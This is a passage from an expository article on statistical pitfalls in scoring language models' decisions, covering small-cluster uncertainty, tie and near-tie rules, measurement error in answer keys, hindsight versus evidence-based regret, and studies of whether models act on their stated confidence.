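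Neither method works for DeLLMa's tasks, because each task has only one cluster. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so with one cluster Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap draws the same harvest every time, so it shows no variation either. Qiu saw this problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. When 40 tasks came from a single code repository, the cluster bootstrap's intervals never contained the score on the full benchmark. With two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time.

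Even a few dozen clusters may be too few. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found in one small-sample setting that with fewer than 20 participants, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value less than 90% of the time. An interval based on an adjusted effective sample size did better in that setting, although it was wider with fewer than ten participants.

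Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formulas when samples are large.) Of the methods they tried on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. This method had an advantage because they simulated the data from the model it assumed. When they varied their assumptions about how well language models perform, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones.

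If a test has very few clusters, the evaluator has to estimate $\rho$ from other data. Qiu used earlier results or a separate pilot test, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For accuracy on a single attempt, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated maths tests. On the programming tasks, coverage reached about 95% even with one repository. But $\rho$ varies between models as well as benchmarks, so an estimate from one model may not suit another.

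No such estimate exists for DeLLMa, but the random fixed ranking gives a rough idea of how wide the interval might be. If we treat the 120 problems as independent, DeLLMa's best Agriculture score is 73% plus or minus 8 points. With a design effect of 25, the margin would be about 40 points.

### More harvests, fewer problems from each

The most effective remedy is to test the model on more outcomes. For a random fixed ranking, averaging over $Y$ independent harvests reduces the standard deviation to $20.5/\sqrt{Y}$ points, so reducing it to 5 points takes 17 harvests. The earlier formula for the number of problems needed to compare two models also works for harvests. If the two models' choices were unrelated and had the spread calculated above, detecting an average difference of 10 points would take about 66 harvests. It would take fewer if the models tended to do well or badly in the same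 years, because some of the luck would cancel out when their scores were subtracted.

Asking about more subsets of the same seven fruits helps much less, because once a perfectly consistent model's ranking is known, all its other answers are predictable. Qiu calculated that on the maths benchmark, using ten variants of each template instead of five would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. An evaluator limited to 120 calls to a model should therefore spread them over as many harvests as the data contain. If each of the 120 problems came from a different, unrelated harvest, the standard deviation for a guessing model would be only about 4 points.

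New outcomes arrive faster for stocks than for fruit, but the months may not be fully independent. If chipmakers lead the market for half a year, a model that always picks them will do well in all six months for the same reason. The half-year is then a better cluster than the month. Simulated outcomes can avoid this problem.

Evaluators should also report the results separately for each number of options, as counts next to the chance level, because "one of seven" is harder to over-interpret than "14%". To learn whether a model chooses worse when it has more options, they need to compare set sizes across many harvests, so that the result for each size doesn't depend on whether the option the model favours happened to be best in one year.

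## How should ties and near-ties be scored?

A chance level of $1/n$ assumes that each problem has a single best option. Sometimes two options turn out equally good, or so nearly equal that no user would care which they got. A model can also produce a tie by naming two options, or by choosing two options equally often when an evaluator samples several answers. The rules for scoring these cases can change a score considerably, and papers seldom state them.

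### Exact ties

Ties are common when outcomes are coarse. For example, all the bets pay nothing if every horse on offer loses, and several programs may solve the same scheduling problem within the time limit. Two fruits, by contrast, will hardly ever earn the same revenue to the cent.

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ options are tied for best, but the answer key marks only one of them as correct. A decision-maker who knew every utility would have no reason to prefer that one, and would score $1/k$ on average by picking among the $k$ at random. The correct answer is often just the tied option listed first, because functions that find the largest number in a list usually return the first one in a tie. A model that habitually picks the first option listed would then get full marks whenever that option is among the $k$.

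The table compares four rules for a problem with options worth 100, 100, 60 and 20. Here, a perfect decision-maker picks one of the two best options at random.

| Rule | Score for picking one of the best two | Average score of a perfect decision-maker | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key names one option | 1 or 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fractional credit of $1/k$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Accept any of the best | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
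| Drop the problem | none | none | none |

Fractional credit removes the luck of which option is listed in the answer key, but a perfect decision-maker still loses half a point. Dropping the problem hides the mistake of a model that picked the option worth 20. Accepting any of the best options is the most sensible rule, and it is also the convention in research on selecting the best of several simulated designs (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020, *Review on Ranking and Selection*). Its only drawback is that the chance level rises from $1/n$ to $k/n$, so the evaluator has to use $k/n$ when correcting for guessing.

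If all the options tie, every pick is right and the chance level is 1, so correcting for chance within that problem would mean dividing zero by zero. An evaluator can avoid this by correcting the overall accuracy with the average chance level, as for sets of different sizes. A full tie then has no effect on the result.

Options that look tied may be incomparable. One crop may earn more while another uses less water, and the farmer may have no settled view on how to trade income against water. An extra $10 would break a true tie, but it might not settle this choice. A single utility number can't distinguish incomparable options from tied ones, so unless the farmer has said how to weigh the two goals, an evaluator should accept either crop.

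### Measuring choices without an answer key

Helzner also counts every option with the highest expected utility as admissible, and regards picking among them as a matter on which the theory gives no instruction. His measure doesn't need an answer key. It assumes that a model picks option $r$ with probability

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\alpha \eta_r}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha \eta_j}},$$

where $\eta_r$ is the option's expected utility, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The number $\alpha$, which Helzner calls sensitivity, describes how closely the choices follow expected utility. At $\alpha = 0$ the model picks at random. As $\alpha$ grows, its choices concentrate on the best option, or divide equally among the best options if several tie.

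The formula handles near-ties without a threshold. The odds of picking the better option $r$ over option $s$ are $e^{\alpha(\eta_r - \eta_s)}$, which approach 1 as the difference shrinks. Picking the worse option therefore barely lowers the estimate of $\alpha$ when the two are close, and lowers it much more when they are far apart.

Helzner tried the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. The models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation in one task, and chose among gambles on urns with partly unknown contents in the other. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Helzner showed each problem three times with the options in different positions because early trials had shown a position bias.

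On the gambles, the estimate of $\alpha$ for GPT-4o fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For two gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.01, the formula implies that the model would pick the better one 75% of the time at the lowest temperature and 63% at the highest. If they differ by 0.05, the figures are 99.6% and 93%. GPT-4o's sensitivity also fell with temperature on the insurance claims. Claude showed no clear trend on either task, but temperature may still have had an effect. Helzner calculates that the insurance test could reliably detect only a slope of at least about 36 units of $\alpha$ per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's slope on that task was about 25.

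The measure can't replace a score against outcomes, because the statistical model infers probabilities and utilities partly from the choices themselves. A language model that misreads every forecast but acts consistently on its misreadings could still receive a high $\alpha$.

### The indifference zone

Under top-choice accuracy, a pick that loses 0.1% of the best option's value is as wrong as one that loses 90%. Statisticians faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s when designing experiments to find the best grain variety or drug. As with the two factory layouts, no experiment of a fixed size can reliably tell apart varieties that are almost equally good.

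Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, set the size of the experiment by asking for a chosen probability of a correct ranking when the averages differ by specified amounts. Researchers now call the smallest difference worth detecting the indifference-zone parameter, $\delta$. Suppose we compare two varieties, the yield of each plot varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and we want a 95% chance of picking the better variety when it leads by $\delta$. The number of plots needed for each variety is

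$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

That is 22 plots if $\delta$ is half of $\sigma$, but 542 if $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$.

Bechhofer's approach gives a guarantee only when the best option leads by at least $\delta$. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, object that the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the top options are close, which are common when there are many options. A procedure could in principle meet the guarantee and still choose a bad option whenever the top two looked similar. Eckman and Henderson recommend using the probability of good selection instead, where any option within $\delta$ of the best is a correct choice. Researchers who study bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly tries options with unknown payoffs, call this "probably approximately correct" selection.

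The same objection applies to an evaluator who drops near-ties from a test. Suppose the options are worth 100, 99.9 and 60, and $\delta$ is 1. Dropping the problem because the top two are close would excuse a model that picked the option worth 60. Good selection still counts that pick as wrong:

| Pick | Top-choice accuracy | Good selection ($\delta = 1$) | Division by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
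| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Random pick, on average | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Exact ties need no separate rule. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) points out that if several options tie for best, accepting any of them is the same as good selection with $\delta$ set to their lead over the next option. An evaluator who accepts only exact ties still needs a tiny tolerance, because computer rounding can make equal values differ. Helzner's simulation code treats expected utilities within 0.0000000001 of the maximum as maximal.

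### Who should set the tolerance, and when?

Eckman and Henderson define $\delta$ as the decision-maker's own tolerance, in the units of the problem. They prefer this to accepting, say, the top two options, because rank doesn't show how much worse a choice is than the best one. The second-best option is almost as good as the best when the options are worth 100, 99.9 and 60, but much worse when they are worth 100, 60 and 59. They also warn that people sometimes set $\delta$ for other reasons. For example, someone may choose a value far below their real tolerance to make a guarantee cover more cases, and then run many unnecessary simulations.

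For a test of language models, the tolerance should come from the intended users or someone who knows their work, and the evaluator should fix it before scoring any model. Otherwise the evaluator could choose a tolerance that makes a particular model win. In the earlier example, one model picks the best option 60% of the time and loses half the value on average when it errs, while its rival is right 50% of the time and loses 5% on average when it errs. If every error loses exactly the average amount, the first model leads by 60% to 50% with a tolerance of 4%, but trails by 60% to 100% with a tolerance of 6%.

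A tolerance in dollars per acre is easier to defend than a percentage, because a percentage depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. With the revenue figures that DeLLMa gave its models, a tolerance of $700 an acre would make both fruits acceptable in three of the 21 pairs (grapefruit and peach, peach and lemon, avocado and grape). In a choice among all seven fruits, it would raise the chance level from 1/7 to 2/7.

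Small losses can also add up, so a tolerance is safe only if the user wouldn't mind losing that amount repeatedly. In the earlier insurance example, a premium of 15 covers a 2% chance of losing 1,000. With a tolerance of 30, always buying insurance is a good selection every time, because in a year without a loss it is only 15 worse than going without. Never buying it is a good selection 98% of the time. Good selection therefore corrects the ranking that accuracy got wrong. But both policies would keep the same scores if the premium were 25, even though insurance would then cost more than the average loss of 20 and going without would be the better policy.

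An evaluator who can't settle on one tolerance can plot the share of picks that fall within $\delta$ of the best for every $\delta$ from zero upwards. The curve starts at top-choice accuracy, with ties accepted, and the area above it equals the mean regret. If a paper reports only mean regret, a reader can still get a lower limit on good selection from an inequality that Eckman and Henderson give:

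$$P(\text{good selection}) \ge 1 - \frac{\text{mean regret}}{\delta}.$$

If the mean regret is 0.2 and the tolerance is 1, at least 80% of the picks must be within the tolerance. The true share can be much higher.

### When the answer key is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows each option's utility exactly. But crop statistics often come from surveys, and a simulator's average varies slightly from run to run. If the best two options are close in utility, errors in these estimates can put the wrong one first.

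Suppose two options truly differ by $d$, and the evaluator measures each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the measurements has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the key names the worse option with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

This probability is 24% when $d = \sigma$, so a model that always picked the better option would score 76% on average. If the key is wrong with probability $q$, a model with a true accuracy of $a$ on two-option problems has an expected score of $q + a(1-2q)$, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the key's. At $q = 0.24$, models with true accuracies of 90% and 70% have expected scores of 71% and 60%, which cuts the gap between them almost in half.

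Errors in the key affect realised utility less than accuracy when options are nearly tied. If the key wrongly ranks an option worth 99.9 above one worth 100, a model that picks the better option scores 0 for accuracy instead of 1, but its normalised utility changes by only about 0.001.

Simulators can reduce the problem by running every option with the same random inputs. Lu and colleagues do this for both market interventions in *CrashGym*, so a run that happens to favour one tends to favour the other as well. If the errors of two options have a correlation of 0.75, the chance of naming the wrong one at $d = \sigma$ falls from 24% to 8%.

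Raising $\delta$ to cover the measurement error is a poor solution if the error is larger than the user's tolerance, because it would credit picks that are worse by an amount the user cares about. Taking more measurements is better where possible.

### The best measured value is too high on average

Measurement error also biases regret. Even if each measurement is right on average, the highest of several measurements tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to come first when its error happens to be positive. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. For two options, the measured best value exceeds the true best value by an average of

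$$\sigma\sqrt{2}\,\varphi(z) - d\,\Phi(-z), \qquad z = \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The bias is largest at an exact tie, where it is $0.56\sigma$, and soon fades as the options move apart:

| True difference between the options | Chance that the key names the worse one | Average excess in the best value |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 36% | $0.35\sigma$ |
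| $\sigma$ | 24% | $0.20\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | 8% | $0.05\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | 2% | $0.01\sigma$ |

If two crops truly differ by $300 an acre and the measurement error is also $300, a model that always picks the better crop will appear to lose about $60 an acre on average, although its true regret is zero.

Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best usually turns out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give its size for three options. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54 standard deviations, and the option that looks best is the best 73% of the time. An evaluator who reports the highest measured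 income as what the best crop can earn will overstate it in the same way.

The bias matters less when we compare models. If the models' picks don't depend on the measurement errors, the bias adds the same amount to each model's mean regret on the same problems, so it cancels when we subtract one model's regret from another's. Percentage reductions are less reliable because the bias stays in the denominator. If a new method cuts true regret from 100 to 50 and the bias is 20, measured regret falls from 120 to 70, a reduction of 42% instead of 50%.

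An evaluator who needs the size of the regret itself can split the measurements in half, using one half to identify the best option and the other to estimate its value. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes this method, the double estimator, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010. It tends to underestimate the best value rather than overestimate it, because the option chosen from the first half is sometimes inferior.

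*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that splitting the data can replace the upward bias of taking the maximum with a larger downward bias. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each option's average when all the measurements are used. If two options differ by $\sigma$, taking the maximum overstates the best value by $0.20\sigma$, but splitting the measurements understates it by $0.31\sigma$. At an exact tie, splitting has no bias. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that standard methods for computing confidence intervals for the best value fail where two averages are equal.

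### Normalised scores near a tie

Dividing by the maximum causes no extra trouble at a tie, but min-max scores and regret divided by the spread are undefined at a full tie and unstable near one. Suppose three options are worth 100, 99.9 and 99.8, and a model picks the middle one. Its min-max score is 0.5, but the score would rise to 1 if the evaluator measured that option 0.1 too high, and fall to 0 if the measurement were 0.1 too low.

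Some evaluators leave out the undefined cases. Chu and Huang, for example, average normalised regret only over decisions with a non-zero spread, so their average covers only decisions in which the choice made a difference. Suppose a test has 100 decisions, 20 of them full ties, and the normalised regrets on the other 80 add up to 8. Mean normalised regret is 10% if the evaluator drops the ties and 8% if the ties count as zero regret. Both methods are reasonable, but a reader can't compare two papers' results without knowing which method each used.

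If accuracy counts full ties as correct but mean regret leaves them out, dividing mean regret by the error rate no longer gives the average loss per mistake. In tests with several steps, a model's early choices may determine how many ties come up later, so dropping ties can mean that models are scored on different sets of decisions.

Dropping near-ties as well is riskier, because the evaluator then selects problems by how they turned out. In the insurance example, dropping every decision in which the options ended up within 30 of each other would leave only the years with a loss. Always buying insurance would then score 100% on accuracy at any premium below 30, even one well above the average loss.

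### Ties in the model's own answer

An evaluator who samples five answers and takes the most common one, as Liu and colleagues did for their self-consistency baseline, may find two options tied with two votes each. Taking whichever is listed first would make the model's score depend on the order of the options. Eckman and Henderson suggest breaking ties at random in selection procedures whose estimates can tie. For scoring, it is better to average the tied options' scores, which gives the same result in the long run as random tie-breaking, without the extra noise.

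The same averaging rule works when a model names two options and recommends neither over the other, since the user could toss a coin between them. If the options are worth 100, 99.9 and 60, naming the first two scores 0.5 on top-choice accuracy, 1 on good selection with a tolerance of 1, and 0.9995 on normalised utility. Naming the options worth 100 and 60 scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 on the same measures. Counting an answer as correct if any named option is the best would give full marks to a model that always listed every option, whereas averaging gives that model the score expected from choosing at random.

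## Should the yardstick be hindsight or the evidence available at the time?

Most of the scores described so far compare the model's pick with the best option in hindsight, which nobody could have identified for certain when the model had to choose. One view is that this is unfair, and evaluators should ask whether the pick was the best one given the evidence available at the time. The opposing view is that evaluators should use hindsight because they know what happened and seldom know which option the evidence supported.

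### The case for the evidence

A sound choice can turn out badly, and a hindsight score then counts it as a mistake. Even a perfect reasoner, who draws every correct conclusion from the evidence, therefore can't expect full marks. The size of the shortfall depends on the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the average amount a decision-maker would gain by learning the state of the world before choosing:

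$$\text{EVPI} = E\Big[\max_a U(a,s)\Big] - \max_a E\big[U(a,s)\big].$$

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average utility of the best option in each state minus the expected utility of the best action given the evidence. For the farmer with three crops, EVPI is 88 − 72 = 16.

Suppose a stallholder decides each evening whether to sell ice cream or soup the next day. Ice cream earns 100 on a warm day and 20 on a cold one, while soup earns 40 and 80. If 70% of days are warm and the stallholder knows nothing else, ice cream is the better choice because its expected utility is 76 and soup's is 52. Someone who always knew the next day's weather would average 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 94 − 76 = 18.

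No model's expected accuracy on this problem can exceed 70%, because ice cream is the best choice only on warm days. The ceiling on the ratio of totals is 76/94, or 0.81, which equals 1 − EVPI/94.

Better evidence raises both ceilings. Suppose a reliable forecast gives a 90% chance of warm weather on three evenings out of four and a 10% chance on the others. Overall, 70% of days are still warm, but the stallholder can now switch to soup when the forecast is cold.

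| Evidence | Best expected utility | Remaining EVPI | Ceiling on accuracy | Ceiling on mean of ratios | Ceiling on ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate records only | 76 | 18 | 70% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Records and forecast | 88 | 6 | 90% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Perfect foresight | 94 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A reader who doesn't know the ceiling can easily misjudge a score. A model with 70% accuracy did as well as possible if it had only the climate records, but no better than a stallholder who ignored the forecast if it had that too. A score well above the ceiling suggests that the model had some other information, such as a memory of the outcomes. If a model given only the records got 85% right over 1,000 independent days, it would be about ten standard errors above the ceiling, which is almost certainly too far to be luck.

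In this example, a single policy reaches all the ceilings for a given kind of evidence. The farmer's problem is different, because choosing rice gives the highest expected accuracy and choosing maize gives the highest expected utility.

### People also judge decisions by their outcomes

Psychologists call this mistake outcome bias when people make it. In the experiment on medical decisions described earlier, Baron and Hershey gave students 140 pairs of cases that differed only in whether the treatment succeeded. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

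With only 20 students, the original experiment could not measure the effect precisely. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the heart-operation case. Ratings of successful and failed operations differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The original students saw both versions, which probably weakened the effect because many of them remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Even among people in the replication who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

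Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to how evaluators score language models. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, and then learns what the gamble would have paid. The average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, even though the man makes the same choice and receives the same $200 in both versions.

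Top-choice accuracy does the same thing more strongly, scoring the man 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. Normalised utility scores him 1 and 0.67. Across all the gambles, changing the result of the option not taken moved the ratings by 5.0 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the option taken.

### The case for hindsight

Despite these findings, Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence of how good a decision was. An observer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to mislead others about what they knew.

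An evidence-based answer key can only be as good as the evaluator's reading of the evidence, and evaluators of language models often miss evidence that the model uses. Suppose the evaluator of the stallholder's decisions works out the key from climate records, but a model notices the forecast in the text it was given. Each time the model recommends soup after a cold forecast, the evaluator records a regret of 76 − 52 = 24. The outcomes would show that the model is right, since its picks earn 88 on average and the evaluator's answer earns 76.

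For many real tasks, experts would disagree about the right reading, and an evaluator could choose the expert whose answer favours a particular model. It is much harder to argue with a published price. (An evaluator still has to choose a utility, such as revenue or profit, but that is equally true of the evidence standard.)

Luck also matters less as the number of independent problems grows. A policy's average realised utility approaches its expected utility, so a model that makes better decisions will eventually score higher. On average, regret against the best action in hindsight exceeds regret against the best action given the evidence by the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The EVPI is the same for every model given the same evidence, so the two kinds of regret rank models identically in a large enough test.

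Smaller mistakes take a larger test to detect. With only the climate records, always selling ice cream earns an average of 24 units more per day than always selling soup, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 55. By the earlier formula, it takes about 41 days to detect this difference reliably from outcomes. If a mistake lost only 2 units a day and the results were equally variable, it would take about 5,900 days. An evaluator who knows the probabilities can calculate either loss without observing any outcomes.

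The argument that luck averages out over many problems supports scoring by hindsight regret or total realised utility. It doesn't support top-choice accuracy or the mean of ratios, because both can score the wrong option higher even in the long run. The argument also requires independent outcomes, and the outcomes of DeLLMa's 120 problems aren't independent because they all depend on one harvest.

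### Splitting regret into belief and action

When the probabilities are known, an evaluator can find out why a choice was bad as well as how bad it was. Sun and colleagues do this for decisions with two possible outcomes. They ask a model for the probability of the event and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. They then compare three actions:

- $\hat a$, the action the model chose;
- $a^{\hat p}$, the best action if the model's stated probability $\hat p$ were correct;
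- $a^*$, the best action under the true probability $p^*$.

If $\ell(a,1)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the event happens and $\ell(a,0)$ is the loss when it doesn't, the expected loss is $L(a,p) = p\,\ell(a,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(a,0)$. Total regret then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

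Belief loss is the utility lost by acting on a wrong probability, and the optimisation residual is the further utility lost when the model doesn't act on the probability it stated.

For example, suppose the true chance of hail is 0.4, a false alarm carries a loss of 3 and a missed hailstorm carries a loss of 7. Warning has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. Warning is the best action whenever the chance of hail is above 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3.

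| Stated probability | Model's action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Warn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Warn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Stay silent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Warn | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A stated probability of 0.9 is badly wrong but has no belief loss, because it leads to the right action. In the last row, the residual is negative because the model chose a better action than its poor stated estimate implied. It may have used a better estimate than the one it stated, or it may have been lucky.

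To compare decisions with different costs, Sun and colleagues divide each quantity by the largest regret possible under the loss function:

$$M(\ell) = \max_y\Big[\max_a \ell(a,y) - \min_a \ell(a,y)\Big].$$

In the hail example, $M$ is 7, so a regret of 1 becomes 0.14. Sun and colleagues warn that average regret also depends on the mix of probabilities and costs in a test, so its values can be meaningfully compared only within one task.

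### What the split shows about current models

Sun and colleagues tested ten models, eight of them at two levels of reasoning. Each problem contains past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, and the chance of a positive outcome depends on how many features are present. The true probabilities range from 2% to 98%, and the models made decisions at nine cost ratios.

With no features or only one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had zero regret at every cost ratio. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too with high reasoning effort. As the number of features grew, these models began to make mistakes, mostly through belief loss. The table gives some results for five features.

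| Model and reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Turning off reasoning barely changed GPT-5.5's belief loss, but it made the residual about four times as large. One possible remedy is for an ordinary program to choose the action from the model's stated probability, much as DeLLMa does in its last step. Total regret would then equal belief loss. Regret would fall from 0.034 to 0.015 for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, but rise from 0.016 to 0.026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, because Gemini's actions were better than its stated probabilities.

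Sun and colleagues ran a follow-up test that helps to explain why GPT-5.5's actions did not always match its stated probabilities. They asked for the probability and the action separately, asked for the action straight after the probability, or supplied the probability without the original data. With medium reasoning, agreement was 98.4%, 99.8% and 100%, respectively. The model could evidently do the calculation, so its few mismatches probably arose because it used a slightly different probability when it chose an action. Without reasoning, agreement was between 87.0% and 89.9% in the three conditions, which suggests that the model had difficulty applying the costs.

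Even invented tasks can leave room for argument about what the evidence supports. The prompts in this study don't state that only the number of features matters, so a model could instead look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one and use the share with positive outcomes. In one check, Sun and colleagues took this share as the correct probability, and average regret fell by 18% with three features and 25% with five. GPT-5.5's regret with medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to almost zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's with high reasoning fell from 0.022 to about 0.003.

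Much of what first looked like poor inference in these two models may therefore be a different reading of the same data, though not necessarily an equally good one. For a new case with two of the five features present, matching the exact features leaves only about five past cases to compare, whereas matching only the number of features present leaves 50. Enough new outcomes from the same process would show which method predicts better.

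### Training beliefs and decisions separately

The split also gave Sun and colleagues separate targets for training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks: the invented data, hail warnings, and decisions based on clinical notes about whether to refer patients for further tests. They rewarded some versions of the model for accurate probabilities and others for good decisions. A third group received each kind of reward on half of the examples. A fourth learned to state a probability and then choose the action that fitted it.

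The next table gives the changes in normalised regret on the hail task, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Reward | Belief loss | Total regret when asked only for a decision | Total regret when asked for a probability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each on half the examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
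| Probability, then matching action | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities made the model's probabilities much better, but the model hardly used them in its decisions unless it had just stated one. Training on decisions improved direct decisions the most but left the model's beliefs nearly as poor as before. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. The shortcut seems to have been fragile, since most of the improvement vanished when the model had to state a probability first. A test that scored only direct decisions would rank the decision-trained model first and would not reveal this weakness.

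Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, showed the same broad pattern, with exceptions. On the hail task, training Llama on probabilities raised total regret by 0.042 even when it stated its probability first. The improvements generally carried over to cost ratios not seen in training. Rewarding decisions, alone or together with probabilities, also helped when the clinical task gained a third option, to defer the decision.

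### Judging a model by its own beliefs

Even if nobody knows the true probabilities, an evaluator can check whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. This check requires neither an answer key nor outcomes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

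$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 91%. A model that is 60% confident should abstain, because answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points on average by its own estimate.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 on three sets of questions, with penalties of up to 100. The models almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made hardly any difference. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled for the size of the penalty. "Rule applied" means the researchers used the threshold formula to decide when the model should have abstained.

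| Model | Decisions that fit stated confidence | Score | Score with rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Applying the rule helped every model, so their stated confidence contained information they weren't using. But the rule couldn't make up for overconfidence. Every score in the table is below zero, the score a model could have got by always abstaining.

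In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about how well models' decisions fit their beliefs. They offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks. The model gained $1 for each task it completed successfully and lost $1 for each one it failed. Before each contract, it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. They ran 512 such series and chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. A model that accepted every contract or none would earn zero on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

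All the models were overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit remained near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little but became much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts from the fifth onwards, and its profits rose. For every model, a threshold on stated confidence predicted nearly all the decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their estimates, but that the estimates were too optimistic.

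The two studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's threshold from its choices and kept the stakes the same. Wang and colleagues calculated the threshold from the stated penalty, and then changed the penalty. A model that accepts whenever it is at least 80% confident, whatever the stakes, would pass the first test and fail the second.

Barkan and colleagues also checked that the models behaved as if they preferred more money to less, but their method guarantees this result. If a model with wealth $w$ is indifferent about a contract when its chance of success is $p_T$, its utility function $u$ must satisfy

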